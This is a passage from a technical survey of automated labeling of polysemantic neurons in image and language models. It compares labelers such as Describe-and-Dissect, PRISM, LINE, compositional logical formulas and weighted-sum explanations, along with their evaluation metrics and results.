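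For neurons in hidden layers, the team used the class or category with the highest IoU as the "correct" label. A cat-and-car neuron in ResNet-50 would therefore have been tested with only one class or category as its correct description. This matters little for comparing formulas, but it means the tests don't show how well metrics work when a complete description has to name two unrelated things.

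In a second experiment, the team scored every pairing of neuron and label in layers where the correct labels were known, and checked whether correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84 and IoU at 0.81. Recall scored 0.67. But adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, a change the next layer could easily cancel out, cut cosine similarity's score from 0.90 to 0.04. The team therefore recommends correlation, though it warns that neurons with known labels may differ systematically from hidden neurons.

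Correlation needs no activation threshold, but an incomplete label can still score higher than a complete one. Suppose that cats activate the example neuron twice as strongly as cars. "Cat face or car front" then has a correlation of 0.95, and "cat face" has 0.89. If cats activate it four times as strongly, the full description falls to 0.86 and "cat face" rises to 0.97. "Cat face" scores higher once the ratio exceeds about 2.4. The full description is still true, but above that ratio, ignoring the difference in activation strength lowers the correlation more than leaving cars out does.

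Labels for real neurons do far worse than "cat face" does here. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human raters to estimate correlation over all images instead of only the top ones. Rating the whole dataset would have cost about $600 per neuron and label, so they showed raters the 90 or so most informative images for each neuron and corrected for the uneven sampling, which cut the cost to $0.72. They tested single-concept labels from five labelers on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, and the average correlations ranged from about 0.07 to 0.24.

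Raters made mistakes on about 13% of the images, which lowers these figures. Graded activations are also harder to match than the on-off ones in the example. But automated scoring gave low values too, with a best average of 0.30. The team suspects that several labelers did poorly because they use only the top images and produce labels too specific to describe weaker activations.

### When a single broad label is correct

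Some neurons respond to a real property that has no common name. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which confused Olah and colleagues at first, respond to fine detail on one side of a small window and smooth, low-detail patterns on the other. This probably helps the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. A labeler that saw a sharp dog on a blurred lawn and a sharp cup on a blurred table might answer "dog or cup". That description could fit every top image and still be wrong, because the neuron should also activate for a sharp bicycle against a blurred street. The section on logical formulas discusses a similar case, a unit whose seemingly unrelated concepts share vertical rails.

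Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we need new words for machines' concepts because they differ from ours. For neurons like these detectors, one newly defined term would be more accurate than a list of familiar objects. But a vague phrase can seem to fit the images that activate a neuron most just as well. "Shiny things" fits both chrome bumpers and cats' eyes, and it is easy to believe once someone has suggested it.

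A proposed property should at least be clear enough for people to apply to new images without seeing the neuron's activations. Agreement about the wording is a weaker requirement, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures by asking people to describe what a unit responds to and calculating how similar their descriptions are. Low agreement would suggest that a phrase is vague, but high agreement wouldn't show that it is clear, since everyone might write the same vague phrase, such as "shiny things".

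Better evidence comes from images on which the broad label and the list make different predictions, like the helicopters and hangars in the aviation example. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* considers whether the cat-and-car neuron might respond to sleekness. Researchers could test this with photographs of dolphins and polished spoons, and of scruffy cats and rusty trucks, which fit "cat face or car front" but aren't sleek. The broad label is better if only the dolphins and spoons activate the neuron, and the list is better if only the cats and trucks do. Researchers could also test whether the property itself drives the activation by removing it from an image while keeping the object, for example by sharpening the blurred background behind a dog.

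Generated images can supply cases that the probe dataset lacks, but they need a suitable comparison. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used an automated method to produce verbal hypotheses about neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, then tested each hypothesis with images generated from it. After adjustments such as shifting and scaling, the best image for a neuron drove its response above the 95th percentile for 96.1% of neurons in area V4, compared with 8.8% for unrelated images adjusted in the same way. The hypotheses therefore contained real information about the neurons. But "cat face" would pass this test for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, because one strongly activating cat image is enough. A broad label would need stronger evidence: most of the images generated from it would have to activate the neuron, including those that show neither cats nor cars.

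## Should a labeler pick one concept or list several?

A complete label for a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts has to name both, yet many labelers filter or combine the top images so that one phrase is enough. Other labelers write several labels per neuron, but their published scores are mostly for the best label or an average, so we have little evidence about whether the second and third labels are true.

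### Keeping only the images that agree

The simplest way to get a single label is to discard the images that don't fit it. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) take the 50 images that activate a neuron most and keep 36. They treat each image as a point in CLIP's image space and choose the set of 36 with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two points in the set. They then arrange these images in a grid and ask GPT-4V, a vision-language model, what the images have in common.

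Hoang and colleagues added this filter because of polysemantic neurons. They wanted one interpretable concept per neuron, and GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the images had no obvious common concept.

Whether the label misses a second meaning depends on how many of the 50 images show it. If 40 show cats and 10 show cars, the filter can drop every car, and the label will be "cat". If 25 show cats and 25 show cars, any 36 of them must include at least 11 of each, so GPT-4V still gets a mixed grid and may refuse or write something vague. The user can take a refusal as a sign that one phrase may not be enough, but gets no such sign from a confident label of "cat".

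Hoang and colleagues tested the labeler on the first 100 last-layer neurons of ResNet-50 and got an interpretable label for 99 of them. FALCON, an earlier labeler that skips neurons it can't explain, got one for 11. As in CLIP-Dissect's last-layer test, though, the neurons had no second meaning for a label to miss. The labels were also not always specific, since the neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads all got "sharks".

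A second test compares generated images of the labeled concept with generated images of closely related concepts, such as other dog breeds for the label "golden retriever". The score is the share of pairs in which the image of the labeled concept activates the neuron more. A CLIP neuron labeled "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984 against alternatives such as tennis merchandise.

This is a stricter test of specificity than a comparison with random images, but like other tests on generated images, it can't reveal a meaning that the label leaves out. For the label "cat", the alternatives would be animals such as dogs and rabbits, so the test wouldn't show whether the neuron also responds to cars.

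### Comparing with images that barely activate the neuron

Top images often share something that has little to do with the activation. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that responds to spider webs, but whose top images nearly all contain spiders as well. To separate the two, they pair each of the 30 top images with the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average. For this unit, the paired images showed spiders and insects without webs.

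The labeler then removes what the two images have in common. Let φ(*x*⁺) be the CLIP vector of a top image and φ(*x*⁻) the vector of its partner, both of length 1. The adjusted vector is

*v* = φ(*x*⁺) − γ ⟨φ(*x*⁺), φ(*x*⁻)⟩ φ(*x*⁻)

where the angle brackets give the similarity of the two vectors and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The labeler adds up the 30 adjusted vectors, with more weight on images that activate the unit strongly, and picks the text label closest to the sum.

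For a cat-and-car neuron, the subtraction keeps both meanings. A cat face's partner might be a cat seen from behind, and a car front's might be a car seen from the side. A car front can't be a cat's partner, because it activates the neuron too strongly. The second meaning is lost in the next step, when the labeler adds cats and cars together and chooses one label for the total. If cats contribute most of the activation, the label will probably be about cats, but if cats and cars contribute about equally, the closest label may describe neither.

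Bouanani and colleagues also used the pairs to get better candidate labels from a vision-language model. They showed it nine top images with their nine partners and asked for three concepts present in all of the top images and absent from the partners. Each of the three labels must therefore fit every top image, so neither "cat" nor "car" would qualify if some top images showed only cats and others only cars.

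The team tested each label by generating images from it and measuring the unit's average activation on them as a share of its maximum on real images. On 200 ResNet-50 neurons, their labels reached 34%, compared with 28% for SemanticLens, the method they extended. Adding the vision-language model's candidates raised this to 41%.

The correlation between label and activation on real images barely improved, averaging 0.24 across two image classifiers and two sparse autoencoders, compared with 0.23 for SemanticLens. So the new labels describe something that activates the unit more strongly, but are hardly more useful for predicting its activations in general. Changing a cat-and-car neuron's label from "animal" to "cat face" would have the same effect.

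Subtracting too much can also remove the concept itself. One unit responded to elephants, and its partner images showed other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, the subtraction removed so much of the animal meaning that the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "african elephant".

### Keeping several candidates

Many labelers generate several candidate labels before choosing one, so they could produce a list by keeping the runners-up. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, tried this with their labeler, Describe-and-Dissect. It works in five steps:

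1. It collects the neuron's top images, including crops of the regions where the neuron is most active.
2. A captioning model describes each image.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the captions and writes five candidate labels that summarize what most of them have in common.
4. An image generator makes ten images for each candidate, and the labeler ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron.
5. Each candidate gets a score based on the ranks of its best images and their similarity to the original top images.

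The standard version returns only the best candidate. The version for polysemantic neurons keeps the top candidates, but if their CLIP similarity exceeds 0.81, it treats them as duplicates and keeps only the best one.

Each of the five candidates is meant to describe what most of the captions share. If half of the captions mention cats and half mention cars, neither "cat" nor "car" describes most of them, and keeping more candidates may only add more vague phrases. Bai and colleagues report a similar failure, in which a neuron they describe as uninterpretable or polysemantic got the label "patterned items".

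In the two examples discussed, the extra labels partly describe the same images in more detail. One neuron's first label describes interiors, and another adds that they are mostly black and white. That detail is useful, but this neuron responds to interiors that are black and white, whereas a cat-and-car neuron responds to cats or cars. A list doesn't show whether its labels should be joined by "and" or "or".

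The 0.81 cutoff is also hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues compared different people's descriptions of the same neuron and found an average CLIP similarity of only 0.79. The people may have noticed different things, but two descriptions of one concept could still fall below the cutoff and count as two concepts. CLIP also gives fairly high similarities to unrelated phrases. Labeling every neuron "depictions" matched the human descriptions slightly better (0.786) than Describe-and-Dissect's labels did (0.777).

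The main evaluation used 800 ResNet-50 neurons. For each neuron, three people saw the top ten images and rated one label from each of four methods on a scale from 1 to 5. Describe-and-Dissect's labels averaged 4.15 and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 3.67, and raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best 51% of the time. This is good evidence that Describe-and-Dissect's first label fits the top images. Bai and colleagues give only examples of the lists and don't score them.

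They point out that a single label with a word like "and" can name several concepts. They still count polysemantic neurons as an open problem for their method and for earlier ones.

### Writing one label per cluster

A more promising approach is to group the inputs first, so that no label has to fit all of them. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this for language models:

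1. They run a large text collection through the model and take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, spread evenly across that range.
2. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest center, divides the vectors into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster, with the strongest words marked, and describes what they share.

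Every neuron therefore gets five labels. PRISM also measures how similar the labels are to one another and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity.

For images, an image encoder such as CLIP would have to replace the sentence encoder, and a vision-language model would have to write the labels. The labeler should also crop each image to the region that activates the neuron. Otherwise, the encoder might group photos by background, putting cats and cars in the same cluster because they were photographed on the same street.

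The probe dataset would also have to be large. Taking 1,000 different images from the top 1% requires at least 100,000 images, twice the size of ImageNet's validation set. Even then, the top 1% can leave out one of the neuron's meanings. If it contains only cats, as it could for the example neuron in the previous section, all five clusters will contain only cats.

To test the labels, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts for each label, then compared the neuron's activations on those texts and on 1,000 others. The score is an AUC, the chance that a random text written for the label activates the neuron more than a random one of the other texts does, so a useless label scores about 0.5. On 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, PRISM's best label scored 0.85 on average. GPT-Explain, an earlier labeler that writes one label per neuron, scored 0.64.

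That comparison favors PRISM because it gets five attempts and keeps the best. Two control experiments show how much the extra attempts help. In one, the team gave each neuron labels PRISM had written for other neurons. In the other, PRISM labeled clusters of random text. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

| Labels given to GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five | Average of the other four |
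|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own labels | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Labels for clusters of random text | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Labels from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The best of five labels taken from other neurons did about as well as the labels GPT-Explain wrote for the neuron itself. A fairer estimate of PRISM's advantage is therefore the difference between 0.85 and 0.65, which is still large. At least one of PRISM's five labels usually contains real information about the neuron.

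Kopf and colleagues tested every label separately but reported only the best score and the average, so individual scores for the second and third labels aren't available. The four labels below the best one averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 for labels from other neurons. This suggests the extra labels contain some information, though much less than the best one. It doesn't show that they name additional meanings, because five versions of the same correct label would all score well.

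The results were weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer language model. The best label averaged 0.71 and all five averaged 0.52, so the other four averaged 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

### Searching with generated images

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guess what a vision neuron responds to, then tests each guess on generated images. The search starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five whose images activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. The language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. An image generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to combine the top three concepts into a broader one, which is scored the same way. LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

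The search can find labels missing from the starting vocabulary. For one neuron, "pool table" looked like a good label at first, but the search found that "weightlifting" activated it more strongly.

LINE also records every concept it tries and its score, so "car front" can remain in the record even if "cat face" scores highest. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest using this history to study polysemanticity. However, LINE searches only for higher activations. ImageNet has five classes of domestic cat, which could fill all five places reserved for the strongest classes. Cars would then appear only if they came up in a random class or one of the language model's guesses.

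The final step can also merge concepts that should stay separate. If the top three concepts were "tabby", "kitten" and "sports car", the language model would have to find one idea that covers them all, when the right answer is two labels. The scoring partly guards against this, because a vague concept wins only if its images activate the neuron more than images of cats do.

The main benchmark evaluates only the winning concept. It compares each neuron's activations on images generated from the label with its activations on other images, using 100 neurons from each of six networks. LINE's average AUC was 0.95. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect.

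LINE has an advantage here because it chooses labels by how strongly generated images activate the neuron. On real images, the correlation between its labels and the activations of the same ResNet-50 neurons was only about 0.08. That was the highest of the four methods tested, but the labels still predict very little about how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs.

OpenMAIA is an agent, a language model that chooses which experiments to run. It can select example images, generate new ones and edit them. Such an agent can be prompted to join unrelated concepts with "OR". It could then test "cat face" and "car front" on separate images and report both, while giving only one label to a neuron that responds only to dogs. A fixed set of five clusters can't adapt in this way, but the agent still has to detect a second meaning before testing it.

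Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, think this kind of testing takes too many resources to run on every feature in a sparse autoencoder. They recommend it as a first pass for the few dozen features that a particular task needs, and say a person should still check the names.

### When a longer list is worse

A labeler that uses a fixed number of clusters will split neurons that have only one meaning. K-means with five clusters always returns five, so a dog neuron might get "puppies", "hunting dogs", "dogs on grass", "dogs indoors" and "dogs with toys". Each label could be accurate, but the list makes the neuron look more complicated than it is and omits the simpler label "dogs". Five clusters are too few for a neuron with eight meanings, so some meanings must share a cluster or be left out.

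Kopf and colleagues defend the fixed number of labels as a compromise between covering more concepts and keeping the list readable. They say that if a neuron has only one meaning, its five labels will be similar, and the similarity score will reflect this. One example supports their claim, since nearly all the labels for a time-related neuron mention units of time. A co-author also labeled the clusters for six cases without seeing PRISM's labels and rated how varied the clusters were. These ratings agreed closely with the similarity scores, but six cases and one rater are too few to establish much.

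The reply works less well when the labels are poor. For Llama, the five labels for a neuron were often hardly more similar to each other than labels picked at random. Kopf and colleagues conclude that Llama's neurons probably respond to more varied things, but the labels predicted activations barely better than chance, so they may have differed because most were wrong. The team leaves the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work.

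A longer list also matches more images by chance. Suppose five labels, unrelated to the neuron or to each other, each fit 10% of all images. One label would fit about one of the neuron's top ten images. The chance that an image fits at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the full list would fit about four. A rater who accepts an image whenever any label fits would prefer the longer list, even though none of its labels describes the neuron.

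Scoring the whole list on all images, including those that don't activate the neuron, removes this advantage. For the example neuron, adding "car front" to "cat face" doubles the IoU from 0.5 to 1. Adding "violin" instead lowers it to 0.33, because the list then covers 100 more images, none of which activate the neuron.

The five dog labels would still pass this test, because each one adds images that activate the neuron. To catch that mistake, a labeler would need to run the same kind of check as in the aviation example on dogs that none of the five labels describes, such as a sleeping adult dog on a city pavement.

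## Can a logical formula describe a polysemantic neuron?

A logical formula specifies how a neuron's labels combine, which a list of labels does not. "Cat face OR car front" covers any region that shows either one, while "cat AND white" covers only regions that fit both. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) presents a labeler that produces such formulas. It often finds concepts that a single label misses, but its formulas still leave out most of a neuron's strong activations.

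### How the search builds a formula

The labeler starts like Network Dissection, by comparing outlined concepts with the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then combines the concepts:

1. It computes each concept's IoU with the active regions and keeps the ten best concepts.
2. It extends each of the ten with every concept in the vocabulary, using OR, AND or AND NOT.
3. It computes the IoU of the new formulas and keeps the ten best.
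4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length, then returns the formula with the highest IoU.

This procedure is a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step. Even so, with a vocabulary of 1,105 concepts, each step tests about 33,000 formulas.

The search scores a second concept by what it adds to the first. For the example neuron that fires on cat faces and car fronts, "tabby" might score well alone, but adding it to "cat face" covers no new images, while adding "car front" does. A labeler that kept the labels with the highest individual scores could return "cat face" and "tabby" and miss the car fronts.

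The search can't build every formula, because each new operator applies to everything before it. The correct formula for a neuron that responds to white cats and red cars is "(cat AND white) OR (car AND red)". The search can build "(cat AND white) OR car", but adding "AND red" would require the cats to be red too.

### What the formulas show about individual neurons

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The probe images came from the scene dataset ADE20k, whose 1,105 concepts include scenes, objects, parts and colors. The best single concept for each neuron, which is what Network Dissection would return, had a mean IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean to 0.099, and longer formulas added little.

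The table shows four of the neurons.

| Neuron | Best single concept | IoU, one concept | IoU, up to three | IoU, up to ten | Mu and Andreas's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | Bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 | Sports fields |
| 16 | Indoor ice rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 | Gyms, windmills and other things |
| 21 | Bookcase | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.116 | Bookcases and fire stations |
| 24 | Fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 | Beds, fireplaces and other things |

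Unit 106 is the clearest success. Network Dissection would label it "bullring", but the ten-concept formula adds pitches, baseball fields and stadiums, batter's boxes, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts. It also excludes football fields and railings. On this reading, the original label was too narrow and the neuron isn't polysemantic.

Unit 16 shows why the maximum formula length matters. Its three-concept formula covers ice rinks, basketball courts and martial arts gyms, so the unit looks like a detector of indoor sports venues. "Windmill" appears only when the formula can include a fourth concept.

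A formula with ten concepts can still miss something that a person sees immediately. Mu and Andreas summarized unit 24 as responding to beds, fireplaces and other things, but beds don't appear in its formula at any of the three lengths. The ten-concept formula has fireplaces, buffets, pulpits and microwaves, followed by exclusions such as "NOT wet bar". Those exclusions raised the IoU by only 0.002 over the three-concept formula, so we learn very little about the neuron from them.

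### The hand count and the vertical-rails neuron

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic because they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 fell into three groups:

- **Related words (50 neurons):** the concepts are similar in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
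- **Unrelated words, shared appearance (28 neurons):** the concepts have little in common as words, but the image regions look alike.
- **Narrower versions of a concept (10 neurons):** the formula excludes part of a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The best-known neuron from the second group has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret the neuron as a detector of vertical rails. The vocabulary has no concept for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them.

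Someone who saw only the formulas would probably have classed those 28 neurons as polysemantic, raising the share from 31% to 53%. So the count depends heavily on whether the person looking at the images finds a shared property. "Vertical rails" is specific enough to check, but Mu and Andreas also put neurons with vaguer readings in this group, such as "dome-like things" for a formula that begins "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct". Someone stricter about what counts as dome-like would have found more polysemantic neurons.

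If the rails reading is right, the neuron should respond to banisters and prison bars, which the formula leaves out, and shouldn't respond to a cradle with solid sides, which the formula includes.

Mu and Andreas did change some images, but to see whether they could use the formulas to fool the network. Pasting a cradle into a photograph of a street could change the network's prediction to "fire escape", though this depended on the cradle's size and position. The result fits both readings, because the formula includes cradles and cradles usually have rails.

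Another of these experiments gives better evidence that a second concept in a formula can affect a network's predictions. One neuron that contributes to the prediction "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same image didn't cause this error in three other networks trained on the same scenes, so the effect seems specific to this network. But these cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the concepts in a formula affect predictions.

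### How much the formulas leave out

An IoU of 0.099 is low. If a formula's region and a neuron's active region were the same size, only 18% of each would overlap the other. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a considerable amount of the neurons' behavior remains unexplained, and suggest noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron and concepts missing from the vocabulary as possible reasons.

The score is still much better than chance. Only 0.5% of positions count as active, so a label unrelated to the neuron would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005, even if it covered every pixel. The average formula scores about 20 times higher than that.

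Part of the problem is location. A scene concept such as "bullring" covers the whole image, while the neuron may be active in only a small part of it, so the IoU can be low even when the formula picks out the right images. Later measurements by La Rosa and colleagues help separate the two problems. They applied Mu and Andreas's method to the last layer of a ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts:

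| | By pixel | By image |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of what the formula covers where the neuron is strongly active | 18% | 53% |
| Recall: share of the strong activations that the formula covers | 15% | 14% |

Precision is much higher when counted by image, so location explains a lot of the low precision, but not the low recall. On average, in 86% of the images that strongly activated a neuron, the active region didn't overlap with the area matching the formula. The formulas therefore fail mainly because they are incomplete, which is also the problem with single labels.

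When the IoU is low, a concept also needs little evidence to enter a formula. Suppose the formula and the neuron share *I* pixels, and their union has *U* pixels. A new concept joined by OR covers *h* more pixels where the neuron is active and *m* more where it isn't. The active pixels are already in the union, so the IoU changes from

*I* / *U* to (*I* + *h*) / (*U* + *m*),

which is an increase whenever *h* / *m* is greater than *I* / *U*. At an IoU of 0.06, this means that a second concept improves the score if the neuron is active on just 6% of the area it adds. That is more than ten times the 0.5% expected by chance, but most people who read "bookcase OR fire station" would assume a much stronger response to fire stations.

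Exclusions are easy to misread for the same reason. At unit 106's final IoU of 0.17, adding "AND NOT football field" improves the score if the neuron is active on less than about 15% of the area this removes. Mu and Andreas describe the neuron as detecting sports fields except football fields, but it may respond to football fields, only less reliably than to other sports fields.

### When a longer formula only looks better

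Raising the maximum formula length can't lower the best achievable IoU on the images used for the search, because every shorter formula is still allowed. Mu and Andreas report that the rise in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant, but some rise was almost guaranteed. The size of the gain for a particular neuron is more informative. Unit 106's IoU more than tripled, while unit 24's barely changed.

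Longer formulas also make neurons look more distinct. When each formula had one concept, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single neuron. With three concepts, 97% did. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are more specialized than one-concept labels suggest. However, there are so many possible three-concept formulas that even fairly similar neurons would rarely get the same one.

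Testing the formula on images that the search didn't use can show whether the extra concepts are real. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024) uses this kind of test for formulas that classify data. As the formulas get longer, accuracy on the training data keeps improving, but accuracy on separate validation data eventually falls, so the method stops lengthening them. A neuron labeler could likewise search on half of the probe images and compute the IoU on the other half.

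*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposes a different way to decide when to stop adding concepts to the formula, based on detection accuracy, which is precision measured in pixels. A second metric is useful because the search has already maximized IoU. But for the example neuron, "cat face" has a precision of 1, so a search that continued only while precision rose would never add "car front".

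### Separate formulas for weaker activations

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of activations, so they can miss a concept that activates the neuron less strongly.

La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest of the activation range. They used k-means to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges by strength, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts in each range. They estimated an upper limit on each formula's IoU and computed the exact value only for promising candidates, which cut the time for one search from over an hour per neuron to under two minutes.

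The table gives their results for the ResNet-18. A "default formula", such as "black OR blue OR grey", is one that the search also tends to return for untrained networks.

| Activations described | Mean IoU | Share of active pixels covered | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.08 | 15% | not reported |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
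| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |

The weakest range has the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. This happens because the active region and the formula have a higher IoU by chance when both cover a large area. If each covered a random 40% of all pixels, the expected IoU would be 0.25. The average IoU over the five ranges is therefore a poor measure of how well the method explains a neuron.

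The middle ranges are more useful, because the search returns few default formulas there and the activations still affect the network's predictions. Masking the activations in any one of the four stronger ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions, compared with 12.9% for the top 0.5%. A description of only the strongest activations therefore omits some that affect the output. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, though, so a weak activation may still matter less than a strong one.

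For some neurons, the formulas become more specific as the activation gets stronger. Unit 455 responds to streets at all activation strengths, but in more specific settings as the strength increases. Other neurons respond to different things at different strengths, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks for unit 368. A label based on that unit's strongest activations would miss at least one of these.

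La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron's weaker activations often lie around the edges of whatever activates it strongly. If a neuron detects windmills, its weaker activations may fall on the surrounding sky, so "sky" could appear in a formula without being a second meaning. Their estimate that about 85% of neurons are polysemantic rests on their own reading of these formulas, and they describe it as subjective.

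### Does a better search help?

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops candidates that score poorly at first and can't undo an earlier choice. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a chosen length. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If another formula is guaranteed to score higher, the search discards the partial formula and all its extensions.

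For a ResNet-18, using formulas of three concepts from a vocabulary of about 1,200, the search took around 96 minutes per neuron, about as long as an ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take about 400 million hours.

Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, another image classifier. For the neurons on which the two searches disagreed, the best formula raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Beam search is therefore not the main reason the scores are low, and even the best three-concept formula leaves most of the activation unexplained.

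Formulas with nearly the same IoU can have different meanings. For one neuron, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, but the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. Under the first formula, a sink must be white to activate the neuron, while under the second, any sink activates it. Because the scores are so close, a different set of probe images could easily reverse their order.

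Sometimes two formulas get the same score. Beam search described another neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so the two formulas cover exactly the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first excludes a combination that never occurs. But the second includes that combination, which the dataset doesn't test either. Since the existing images can't distinguish the two formulas, an edited or generated image of a ball pit in a dining room could help decide between them.

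## Can a weighted sum of concepts describe a polysemantic neuron?

A weighted sum such as "4 × cat face + 1 × car front" can describe a neuron that cat faces activate four times as strongly as car fronts. A logical formula can't represent this difference because it treats the neuron as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) proposed weighted sums in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* after finding that the images that activate a neuron most strongly account for very little of its effect on the network.

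### What the top images leave out

Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in ResNet-50 in turn by setting its activation to zero, and recorded how the network's answers changed on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They define the neuron's impact on one image as

*I* = (Δ*A* − Δ*L*) / 2

Δ*A* is the neuron's effect on accuracy. It is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, negative if it does so only without the neuron, and zero otherwise. Δ*L* is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, where a high loss means the network gave the correct class a low probability. Both are fractions of the network's total over all images. A positive impact means the neuron helped.

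The top images' share of the impact is the sum of the absolute impacts on those images divided by the same sum over all images.

| Images, ranked by activation | First layer | Last stage (layer 4) | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

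MILAN labels a neuron from its top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect from its top 100. Those images account for about 0.3% and 1.5% of the neuron's impact, respectively. Each of the top 15 has about nine times the impact of an ordinary image, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total.

This measure probably makes the impact look more evenly spread than it is. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every image would give later layers no information about the image. Setting it to zero would still change the loss on every image, though, and the top 10% would account for roughly 10% of the impact. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average instead of zero would avoid this.

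### How to fit the sum

The method starts with a table of probabilities, with a row for each concept and a column for each image. In one version, the probabilities are 1 or 0 and come from ImageNet's labels for classes and broader categories. In the other, they come from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP whose training suits it to images that contain several concepts. A photo of a dog in snow can therefore get a high probability for both "dog" and "snow". Oikarinen and Weng calibrated SigLIP against the ImageNet labels and gave it 8,438 concepts, drawn from class names, Network Dissection's concepts and common nouns.

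They then look for weights that minimize

‖*w*ᵀ*P* − *q*‖² + λ*R*(*w*)

where *P* is the table, *q* lists the neuron's activations, *w* holds one weight per concept, and *R* is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Because *q* includes the weak activations as well as the strong ones, a concept can earn a weight by explaining either.

The penalty alone didn't reliably produce sums as short as five concepts, so a greedy search shortens them. It tries the ten concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that most improves the correlation between the sum and the real activations on separate validation images. It repeats this until it has ten concepts or no concept adds at least 0.02 to the correlation. The whole process takes about four seconds per neuron.

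A weighted sum solves the earlier problem with the example neuron that fires on 100 cat faces and 100 car fronts. If cats activate it four times as strongly as cars, the incomplete label "cat face" has a higher correlation than "cat face or car front", but "4 × cat face + 1 × car front" has a correlation of 1. If cats activate it five times as strongly, though, "cat face" alone reaches 0.98. Adding cars would raise the correlation by slightly less than 0.02, so the search would leave them out.

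Sums also poorly describe neurons that respond only to a combination of concepts. For a neuron that responds only to white cats, "cat + white" wrongly predicts some activation for black cats and white refrigerators.

### Neuron 136

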